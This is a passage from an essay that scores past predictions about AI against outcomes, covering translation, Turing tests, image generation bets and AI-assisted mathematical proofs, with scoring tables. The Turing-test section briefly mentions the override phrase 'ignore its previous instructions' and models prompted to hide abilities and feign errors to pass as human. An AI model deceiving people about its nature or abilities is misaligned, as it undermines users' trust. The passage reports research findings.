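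In the table, the 1966 plan counts as a forecast that a program would name tools and cups by the end of August. Its delay factor is huge mainly because the predicted wait was only eight weeks. The delay factors for Hinton's claims are based on his five-year date. The wait for the capability claim runs to May 2025, when he admitted he had been wrong about the timing, and for the adoption claim to May 2026.

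| Claim | Date | Verdict | Delay factor | Style of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus: digital computers will not recognise varied and distorted patterns | 1965 | Failed (2012 at the latest) | None | Impossibility argument |
| Papert: a program will name objects such as tools and cups by the end of the summer | 1966 | Came true late (2012 at the latest) | At most about 300 | Not stated |
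| Karpathy: computers are very far from understanding a funny photograph | 2012 | Not checkable | None | Argument from present failure |
| xkcd: recognising a bird in a photo will take a research team five years | 2014 | Failed (2014) | At most 0.2 | Argument from present failure |
| Hinton: deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years | 2016 | Failed | At least 1.7 | Trend extrapolation |
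| Hinton: hospitals will soon have little need for new radiologists | 2016 | Failed | At least 1.9 | Inferred from the capability claim |
| Gans and co-authors: people will keep several roles in medical imaging in the medium term | 2018 | Still open | None | Study of the job's separate tasks |

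## Translation, conversation and common sense

Translators need everyday knowledge, as viewers do to see the joke in Karpathy's photograph. Machine translation researchers argued early on about whether a computer could have that knowledge. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argued that it could not, and that computers would therefore still need human help to translate well.

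### The box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work out what "pen" means in a very short story. A boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a playpen, and anyone who knows English picks the playpen without thinking.

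Both readings are grammatical, so a program can't choose between them from grammar alone. Readers choose correctly because they know a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. No dictionary or program of the time gave a computer this knowledge. Bar-Hillel thought supplying all such knowledge would take a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he dismissed as "utterly chimerical".

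The American mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested a way to resolve ambiguous words in 1949, in a memorandum that started much of the research. He thought the meaning would become clear if the machine looked at enough words on either side of the ambiguous one. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers and that Weaver had wrongly assumed it would work for computers too. A program might treat "inkstand" as a sign that "pen" means the writing tool. It would then translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly and get "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

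Colleagues usually asked Bar-Hillel why nobody could build a system that had the missing knowledge. He answered that people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People can't store all of these facts, so they must infer them when needed. He granted that a machine might conceivably make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for how it would. This concession weakens his argument a good deal, because he had claimed a limit on every imaginable program but was now relying on the lack of a proposal so far.

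He wrongly assumed that somebody would have to write the encyclopedia. A large language model picks up much of that knowledge while learning to predict text. People often write about toddlers in playpens and pens in pockets, but hardly ever about boxes inside writing pens. A network predicts such text better if its internal numbers reflect which things fit inside which, so training adjusts the numbers that way without anyone entering facts about size. Weaver was nearly right about context, since the words around "pen" are enough if the machine has already learned from an enormous amount of other text.

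*Beyond rating scales* describes two standard collections of language tasks, which include choosing the right sense of an ambiguous word. By September 2022, twenty models had higher overall scores than people. This doesn't prove that every one of them was better at choosing word senses, but it strongly undermines Bar-Hillel's claim about imaginable programs. His other main premise, that translators need to know about the world as well as about words, has held up. Language models succeeded by acquiring something that serves the same purpose as such knowledge. Whether they understand what they translate is a separate question, which Searle's Chinese room addresses.

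### "None is in immediate prospect"

Bar-Hillel also warned researchers not to be misled by early success. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English versions. A program that settles all but four of the words, and leaves three options for each of those, cuts the number to 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), so the work seems nearly finished. Bar-Hillel expected the rest to take many times the effort already spent, with a few per cent "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". He wanted computers to do part of the work and a human editor to finish it.

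Bar-Hillel's forecasts became bolder. In 1960 he said only that fully automatic, high-quality translation would not arrive in the foreseeable future. Bar-Hillel (1962) reported that he and a growing minority were almost certain that the quality of fully automatic translation would "never approach" that of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts. In the same passage he reported a view that the field was stuck and probably needed a radical change of approach.

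The cautious forecast held for decades. The field did need a radical change, which came with deep learning. After that, the prediction of "never" proved wrong. By 2018 developers were publishing charts that rated their systems nearly as good as human translators, and the systems have improved since.

The American government's advisers reached a similar view of the near future. In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed a committee, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, to study translation by computer. The committee defined machine translation as turning text in one language into useful text in another without human translation or editing. By that standard, Pierce (1965) wrote, there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, and "none is in immediate prospect".

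The committee published this verdict in *Language and Machines* (1966), usually called the ALPAC report after the committee's initials. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had projects, including Georgetown University, the University of Texas and the CIA. The committee's forecast clearly held, but it was a safe one because it covered only the immediate future and set a strict standard.

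### His towels and her towels

Half a century later, *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (Hofstadter, 2018) tested Google Translate, which by then used deep learning, on a remark about a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car, his towels and her towels". In French the word for "his" or "her" agrees with the thing owned, not the owner, so both cars came out as "sa voiture" and the contrast disappeared. Hofstadter then wrote a French version that made the owners' sexes explicit, but Google Translate turned it back into English as "his own car and his own car".

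Hofstadter found similar mistakes in other languages. A German passage said that female scholars had no place in the universities of the time, but the program translated the word for female scholars as "scientists" and lost the point about women. In a Chinese memoir, it turned a man who supervised graduate students into a graduate student. Hofstadter said that nearly every paragraph he tried from the books he was reading produced blunders, and that he had not picked unusually hard passages.

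Hofstadter blamed these errors on a lack of ideas. He argued that the program related words only to other words, never to situations in which a couple might have embroidered towels. He doubted a friend's suggestion that a database a million or a billion times bigger might be enough to translate anything almost perfectly. He thought machines might one day translate jokes, plays and his own essays, and called it "facile nonsense" to say that silicon could never deal with meaning. But machines would first need to be as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people are, which he believed was "extremely far away".

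That forecast can't be checked, because it has no date and nobody has a test for being full of experiences. His explanation has held up badly. He thought that statistics about words could not replace ideas, and language models have gone much further with such statistics than he expected. They also had better designs and training methods, so their success doesn't show that his friend's bigger database alone would have been enough.

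*Making AI meaningful again* (2019) used Hofstadter's French example to make a more technical case. It rated the Transformer poorly. This network design had scored 28.4 out of 100 for English to German and 41.8 for English to French on a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. The paper argued that the Transformer's internal numbers captured word forms and grammar but not meaning, and that nobody could list every context in which a sentence might occur and add the list to the training data. The second argument is very close to Bar-Hillel's objection to the encyclopedia, and it failed in the same way. BERT, one of the first widely used language models, was already a Transformer and learned from contexts nobody had listed.

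Hofstadter later gave nonsense in Swedish to Google Translate and a rival, DeepL. Mind Matters' *What Happens When You Feed a Translation Program Utter Nonsense?* (2022) quotes his remark that the programs had improved. His 2018 sentences are no longer much use as a test because they and his own translations have been online for years.

Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who reviewed Hofstadter's book, has kept a more useful record. From 2016 he collected simple sentences that translation programs got wrong, and retested them every few months. In the version titled *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences* (Davis, 2023), ChatGPT made mistakes in 13 of 20 cases. Many of the mistakes involved people's sex, as Hofstadter's examples had. For example, ChatGPT translated "they" in "they gave birth" with the French word for a group of males.

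Davis chose the sentences because programs failed on them, and he warns readers not to treat the list as a serious benchmark. A score of 13 errors in 20 is therefore weak evidence of how the programs handle ordinary text. The comparison over time is more informative, and Davis found that the programs had improved steadily.

### Five minutes with a machine

Turing (1950) predicted that by about 2000, computers would converse well enough to fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time after five minutes. In his original version of the test, the questioner types to a person and a machine and has to say which is which. People sometimes treat 30% as the pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) notes that the figure comes from Turing's forecast and is not part of the test. Researchers now usually require 50%, the rate expected if questioners guessed at random.

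In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a simplified Turing test with 500 people recruited online. Each questioner talked for five minutes to a single partner, either a person or a program, then judged which it was. Questioners took GPT-4 for a person in 54% of games and GPT-3.5 in 50%. They took real people for people in only 67%. To find out how gullible the questioners were, Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules and originally posed as a psychotherapist. Questioners took it for a person in 22% of games.

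Turing's version is harder for the machine, because the questioner can compare it directly with a person. In tests of this kind with older language models, questioners spotted the machine more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen (2025) tested newer models in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives the full results from 1,023 games played by 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online. Some models received only brief instructions to seem human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang.

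| Program | Persona | Questioner chose the program | Questioner chose the person | Within Turing's 70%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | 27% | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 44% | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | 62% | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | 64% | Yes |
| ELIZA | No | 23% | 77% | No |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | 79% | No |

Turing's fifty-year prediction came true about 25 years late, a delay factor of 1.5. That is very good for a forecast made when the Manchester computer he described could store only about ten pages of text. But his estimate of the storage required, about a billion binary digits (125 megabytes), was much too low. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, each of which takes up several binary digits.

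The forecast was also less demanding than it sounds. ELIZA fooled 27% of the online questioners, three points short of Turing's figure, so careless questioning accounts for part of any machine's score. GPT-4.5's 73% is much stronger evidence, because questioners picked it as the human far more often than they picked the actual human.

The models won mainly by seeming like ordinary people. Questioners most often made small talk (in 61% of games), asking about such things as the other party's job or day. They did best when they typed nonsense or told the other party to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this. Turing had predicted that a machine would have to hide its strengths, and suggested it could get some sums wrong on purpose. In 2024, Jones and Bergen instructed GPT-4 not to know too much, especially about mathematics and languages, and to make occasional spelling mistakes.

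According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen doubts that this is the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind. He may be right, but Turing's forecast was about what questioners would conclude, so how the machine persuaded them doesn't affect whether it came true.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute conversations, using LLaMa and the newer GPT-5. Participants exchanged nearly three times as many messages, and models still passed.

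Turing also expected that by 2000 educated people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He did not say how to measure educated opinion, so that prediction cannot be checked.

### Kurzweil's bet with Kapor

Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass a much harder version of the Turing test by 2029. They staked $20,000 for charity (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*), and *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules.

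Three judges each interview the computer and three people by text message, spending two hours with each candidate, for a total of 24 hours per trial. A session must include at least three trials. The computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people. A committee appoints the judges and tries to prevent cheating. It has one member from each side and a third chosen by those two.

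A two-hour interview gives a judge 24 times as long as Turing's questioner had. The judges may also be more skilled than students or paid volunteers, because the committee can choose people who know the usual signs of a language model. The San Diego results are therefore encouraging for Kurzweil but do not settle the bet.

Kurzweil did not claim victory in 2014, when some people announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he tried the chatbot, found it lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. The bet is still open. In one snapshot of *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 524 forecasters together gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance.

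### Common sense, typed in or learned

Some enthusiasts tried to write the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had called chimerical. In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project in which people entered everyday facts by hand in a logical notation. The program could then infer further facts, much as people do about the eight chairs. Lenat hoped that once it had enough facts, it could learn the rest by reading ordinary text. Language models succeeded by training on text from the start, without first being given a store of facts.

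Researchers also needed a test of common sense that a program could not pass with simple tricks. In 2011 the Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schema, named after Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU. In a well-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to say what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "big" is changed to "small". Because only one word differs, noticing which words are nearby helps a program little, and guessing gives the right answer half the time. As in Bar-Hillel's story, the reader has to know that a thing must be smaller than its container.

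The schemas became part of SuperGLUE, one of the two collections of tests on which language models had outscored people by 2022. Those models learned from text and had no experience of packing a suitcase. Their scores are good evidence that text contains much of the knowledge that Bar-Hillel and Hofstadter thought a machine would lack, though a fixed set of published puzzles can't show how reliably a model will use that knowledge elsewhere.

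### A red basketball in a cathedral

Bar-Hillel's two sentences about the pen and the inkstand contain the same words, so a translator has to notice how they are arranged. Programs that generate pictures from a description had the same difficulty with the arrangement of words in 2022. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside it. The pictures had the right general character, but the program couldn't follow such complex instructions.

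Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems and expected them to disappear after "a few months of future research". Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* quotes a commenter, Vitor, who objected that such systems had no internal model of the world and thought this was "the very heart of the issue".

Alexander made a bet with a commenter. According to Surge AI, a company that collects human ratings of AI output, the bet required a program to produce an accurate picture for at least three of five descriptions by 1 June 2025, with ten attempts at each. The descriptions included an astronaut holding a fox that is wearing lipstick and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball.

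Alexander declared victory within months, based on pictures from Google's Imagen, but they failed an independent evaluation. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters gave a 90% chance that a program would succeed in 2023. None did, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.81. When Surge AI tested newer programs, one put a top hat on a cat correctly in nine pictures out of ten but drew the farmer with a red basketball correctly in only two, because most of the basketballs came out orange.

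About six months before the deadline, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* found that Google's latest program could handle four of the five descriptions. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander (2025) treats ChatGPT 4o's success in June 2025 as decisive.

Alexander won the bet, but the problem took about three years to disappear, not the few months he had expected. If "a few months" means six, the delay factor is 6. He had reasoned from the past gains of larger models, and he predicted the direction of progress correctly but overestimated its speed.

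The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, accepts that Alexander won on the exact terms. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he objects to the wider conclusion that AI has mastered compositionality, the ability to build or understand a whole from its parts. He is right that five pictures can't establish this, but success on the descriptions still counts against the claim that programs would need a different kind of internal model to handle such descriptions.

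### Marcus's examples

In 2020 Marcus published simple questions that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had answered badly. He argued that its answers were unreliable because it had no clear sense of what concepts mean. In a later discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a commenter told him that newer models handle all these examples perfectly well. Marcus replied that his main claim, made in 2022, was that "pure scaling" of training data would not solve hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) or reasoning.

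The examples described GPT-2 accurately but were poor evidence about its successors. Turing had criticised this kind of inference in 1950. He wrote that people see many machines that can do only one narrow thing and conclude that all machines must be that limited, although many of the limits come from a small memory.

Marcus's claim about scaling is not checkable under the rules in section 1. He didn't say how few errors would count as a solution, and companies have changed their training methods as well as adding data, so a model that reasons well might owe its success to something other than scale.

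### Old examples and new ones

When a model solves a problem that sceptics published years ago, the sceptics can fairly reply that the answer may have been in its training text, as with Karpathy's photograph. Companies may also train their models on well-known failures. A fairer test uses examples that can't have been in the training text.

Davis's small changes to his own sentences show why this matters. He asked for a French translation of "The mechanic we called to fix the clocks has stopped working." French uses different verbs for a person working and a machine working, so the correct translation depends on recognising that the mechanic, not the clocks, has stopped. Google Translate got this right, but failed when Davis made both nouns plural. DeepL translated the plural version correctly, but failed when the mechanics were repairing "the clock and the dishwasher". Bing Chat, which probably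 used GPT-4, got all three right.

In another sentence, about a doctor and her sister, Google Translate and ChatGPT wrongly used the French pronoun for a group that includes a man, but they used the correct one when Davis changed the doctor to a secretary. The programs had evidently learned from text to treat doctors as men, and this outweighed the word "her". A program that learns from text can therefore rely on a stereotype instead of understanding the sentence. Still, Bing Chat's success with the mechanics suggests that the larger model relied less on familiar wording.

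Conversation is a better source of new examples, because questioners make up their questions as they go along. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test in Finnish. The researchers predicted beforehand that Finns would spot the model more often than chance, because the language and local culture would give it away. In 36 games, the final verdict was right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The sample is small, but the questioners were trying to catch the model out, and the researchers' prediction failed.

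Speech was much harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best system's spoken English to be human 38% of the time, compared with 87% for real speakers. This doesn't affect the verdict on Turing's forecast, because he deliberately limited his test to typed messages. But the results for text are weak evidence of whether a machine could pass for a person on the telephone.

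### Marcus and Brundage on 2027

At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks in the bet, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by then. Some test ordinary understanding, such as following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh. Others require writing legal briefs without invented cases, or more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs.

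Three tasks are much harder: writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human involvement. Brundage needs AI to succeed at one or more of them, because otherwise it could score no more than seven. A panel of judges will decide, which may take months.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to charity, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000. At those odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 91% (20,000 ÷ 22,000). Marcus needs only a 9% chance, but the two men warn readers not to infer Marcus's real beliefs from the odds.

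In an early snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance. The bet remains open, and the snapshot is too old to be a good guide to who will win. Forecasters on another Metaculus question gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030. They evidently had few doubts that AI would achieve the kind of understanding that Bar-Hillel and Hofstadter had written about.

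In the table, Bar-Hillel's "foreseeable future" counts as about thirty years.

| Claim | Date | Verdict | Delay factor | Style of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: a machine will fool average questioners at least 30% of the time in about fifty years | 1950 | Came true late (2025) | 1.5 | Not stated |
| Bar-Hillel: no imaginable program will work out which "pen" is meant | 1960 | Failed (2022 at the latest) | None | Impossibility argument |
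| Bar-Hillel: no fully automatic translation of high quality in the foreseeable future | 1960 | Held | None | Impossibility argument |
| Bar-Hillel: fully automatic translation will never approach the quality of qualified translators | 1962 | Failed | None | Argument from present failure |
| Pierce's committee: no machine translation of general scientific text in immediate prospect | 1965 | Held | None | Argument from present failure |
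| Kurzweil: a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, under the rules of his bet with Kapor | 2002 | Still open | None | Trend extrapolation |
| Hofstadter: machines are extremely far from translating admirably | 2018 | Not checkable | None | Argument from present failure |
| Marcus: pure scaling will not solve hallucinations and reasoning | 2022 | Not checkable | None | Argument from present failure |
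| Alexander: image programs' trouble with complex descriptions will disappear within a few months | 2022 | Came true late (2025) | About 6 | Trend extrapolation |
| Alexander: a program will manage three of five set pictures by June 2025 | 2022 | Held | About 1 | Trend extrapolation |
| Brundage: AI will be able to do eight of ten set tasks by the end of 2027 | 2024 | Still open | None | Not stated |
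| Finnish researchers: Finns will spot a language model more often than chance | 2026 | Failed (2026) | None | Not stated |

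## Mathematical proof

Theorem proving seemed to suit computers better than conversation did, because every step of a proof follows exact rules. People disagreed about whether machines would ever find proofs that mattered to mathematicians, or would only calculate and check. In 1960, Herbert Gelernter predicted that machines would start proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years (see section 3).

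Gelernter supported his forecast by recalling that, three years earlier, most experts had wrongly thought a geometry program like his would not exist by 1960. This was weak support, because people can underestimate one program and still be right about a much harder task. In 1965 Dreyfus called the forecast the field's first prediction with a short enough deadline to have failed already.

Some experts also gave Gelernter's program too much credit. W. R. Ashby, a leading authority on such machines, praised it for finding a new proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the theorem, which says that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, was one of the first in Euclid. The "new" proof dated back to Pappus, in about AD 300.

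In logic, programs did better when they imitated human thinking less. Hao Wang's program used no heuristics and took less than five minutes to prove all 52 theorems that Newell, Shaw and Simon had given their own program. Dreyfus knew of this result but still expected very limited success in areas of mathematics that have no mechanical test for whether a statement is provable.

### Four colours and the Robbins conjecture

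In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the infinite variety of maps to a finite list of arrangements, then used a computer to work through the list, which was far too long to check by hand. Proofs of this kind, which check every case, were controversial because people could not follow them line by line. The encyclopedia article *Computer proof* contrasts them with the proof of the Robbins conjecture, which people can read, though with difficulty.

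The Robbins conjecture concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 E. V. Huntington showed that all of it follows from three equations. Two of them say that the order and grouping of terms don't matter. Herbert Robbins conjectured that a simpler equation could replace the third:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Here + means "or" and n means "not". The equation is true in Boolean algebra because x is exactly what "x or y" and "x or not y" have in common. Proving that the rest of Boolean algebra follows from it was hard. Robbins and Huntington could not do it, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students later studied the problem too.

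On 10 October 1996, after a search of about eight days, a program called EQP proved that every Robbins algebra is Boolean. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) explains that S. Winker had already done part of the work by hand in the early 1980s, with some insight from earlier computer searches. Winker proved that it would be enough to show that every Robbins algebra has elements C and D satisfying n(C + D) = n(C). EQP showed that such elements always exist.

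William McCune, who wrote EQP, also guided the search. Mathesis Universalis (1997) quotes him saying that solving the problem was not a matter of "giving the conjecture and pushing a button". He ran the program many times, looked at its output and adjusted its settings. One setting limited the ways EQP would try to make two expressions match. Hurd's *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* gives an example in which this setting cut the number of possible matches from 1,044,569 to 139.

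Still, EQP contributed much more than the computer of 1976 had. It found a chain of deductions that nobody had known, and Hurd calls it the first computer to find a checkable proof of a theorem that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. The theorem was less central to mathematics, however. The online post *breakthrough in AI* places it on the fringe between mathematics proper and mathematical logic, though it says the theorem was not a toy problem.

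### Two forecasts for the Mathematical Olympiad

Contest problems are a different kind of test, because people already know the solutions. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives teenagers six problems that need written proofs. In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on the risks of advanced AI, looked for a disagreement that could soon be settled, and found that they disagreed about whether an AI would win an IMO gold medal by 2025.

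*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which Christiano posted in early 2022, puts his probability of an AI meeting the challenge below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%. Christiano thought the hardest Olympiad problems, especially those of no standard type, would be very hard for machines. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any IMO from 2022 to 2025.

He thought gold was more likely because a contestant can sometimes win it by solving four problems out of six. Some problems are nearly mechanical, and a machine with four contests to try might get an easy set. According to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a betting market page, he first put the chance below 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking at actual problems and medal thresholds.

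Yudkowsky gave less of an argument. He said his probability was at least 16% and that he would want to look at the available measures of progress before going higher. Christiano linked the figure to Yudkowsky's general view that the future is hard to predict. One commenter, a former Olympiad silver medallist, argued in more detail that existing algebra software could probably solve most geometry problems, so an AI might need to solve only an easy problem in combinatorics and one in algebra or number theory to have a chance of gold. He thought solving the hardest problem was much further off.

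In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that their experimental language models had each solved the same five problems, just enough for a gold medal. According to OpenAI's post, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, its model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so it did not rely on the specialised algebra software the commenter had in mind.

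Christiano accepted that he had lost. He had given gold a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky had given it 16%, so their Brier scores are 0.85 and 0.71. Both scores are poor because both men thought gold unlikely. Christiano had said in advance that a gold would earn Yudkowsky, whose probability was twice his, one "bit" of credit, and that he would raise his own probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%.

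The result is better evidence about their estimates than about their reasoning. Both models failed on the hardest problem of 2025, as Christiano expected. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems they solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any an AI had solved. An easier set of problems could therefore have given AI a gold medal without any new ability, much as Christiano had feared when he doubled his estimate.

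### Effort and insight

Research mathematicians work on problems without known solutions or set time limits. Progress in research may depend on insight as well as grind, the distinction introduced in section 2. Armstrong and colleagues returned to this distinction in 2014, noting that project managers can often estimate how long grind will take, at least if they are not directly involved in it.

Their example of a problem that needs insight was again the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. If this is true, the number of primes below any given size stays close to the value given by a known formula. Armstrong and colleagues argued that if building human-level AI was a problem of that kind, forecasts of its date needed much wider margins of error. They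 added in a footnote that the difference between grind and insight is one of degree.

For a while the example seemed to hold up. Quanta Magazine wrote in 2024 that mathematicians had "no idea" how to prove the hypothesis. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but had improved on a related result about prime numbers. Scientific American's *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* said the hypothesis was no closer to a proof than it had been a week before.

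### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the Riemann proof he had found with Claude. It was the latest of several such results that year. In May an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had worked on the problem, calling this "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Three days after the Riemann proof, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s.

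Alpöge released no ordinary paper. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day after four checks:

- The statement is the right one. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained the Riemann hypothesis in a form that experts had vetted.
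- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same result.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar-looking one. Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
- The logic is valid. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Rubinstein (2026) reports a separate set of checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, in which an independent program examined all 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. McCune used the same basic safeguard in 1996, when he had a very simple program check the Robbins proof because, he wrote, proofs found by programs are "always questionable".

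A check of this kind applies only to the Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper arguing that OpenAI's written proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the Lean proof released with it. The Riemann proof had no written version that could differ from the Lean code, but nobody could yet explain the proof. By 22 November, Rubinstein had a 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems, which still relied on thirteen unproved steps.

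Alpöge had spent months working with Claude. The proof did not come from a single prompt, and Claude did more than tidy up a human proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge's timeline of the main advances runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result that Alpöge built on, to 16 November. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler "toy" problem, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real one. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

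Alpöge gives one example of what Claude contributed. The argument needs a long chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested using √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand. Alpöge thought this one line would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Sceptics had expected people to supply this kind of idea about how to build a proof.

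So Claude did much more than check and calculate, but the Riemann proof doesn't show that it could have produced it without an expert. OpenAI's release of October 2026 is better evidence on that point, although none of its results was as famous as the Riemann hypothesis. According to Torres's summary of a Quanta report, the release contained 377 results, most of them from a single prompt.

### Was insight the wrong example?

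Armstrong and colleagues were right that nobody could forecast the date. Just before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035, and as recently as July they had expected one in the 2040s. Mowshowitz notes that many of them rarely update their numbers, so the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026. Claude did no better when asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window. It gave 0.05% and described any estimate above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated.

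It was a mistake to expect a long wait just because a problem needed a new insight. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said in an interview that people prize such problems because they are fairly sure a solution will need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes this and reports that Tao also speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. He may well have been right that the proof needed a new connection. But if nobody can say when an idea will come, it might come next month as easily as in 25 years, and a careful forecast must allow for both.

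Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a list of famous problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81.

People also misjudged how long laborious work would take. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and translating his 129-page proof into Lean was a matter of labour, since the main ideas already existed. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports Anthropic's statement that Claude did in 11 days what people had expected to take years. According to Anthropic, people sometimes commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was a one-line statement of the goal. The time needed was hard to estimate because the AI agents doing the work kept getting faster.

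The distinction between insight and grind is still useful, but it no longer separates machines' work from people's. Quickly trying many ideas and having a computer reject the bad ones may turn part of the search for an insight into grind. Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because Lean can determine with certainty whether a proof is correct. Novelists and company directors have no such checker, so it would be rash to infer from the Riemann proof that machines will soon have equally good ideas in all other fields.

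### What mathematicians said they would still do

Mathematicians' predictions about their own role have tended to be hard to test. In 2024 Tao said that OpenAI's o1 model was far from a true research assistant, and that mathematical research would always need both people and AI. The Decoder reports that he based this on their complementary strengths. The first remark described one model and soon went out of date. The second has no end date, so it can't be settled by the number of theorems machines prove.

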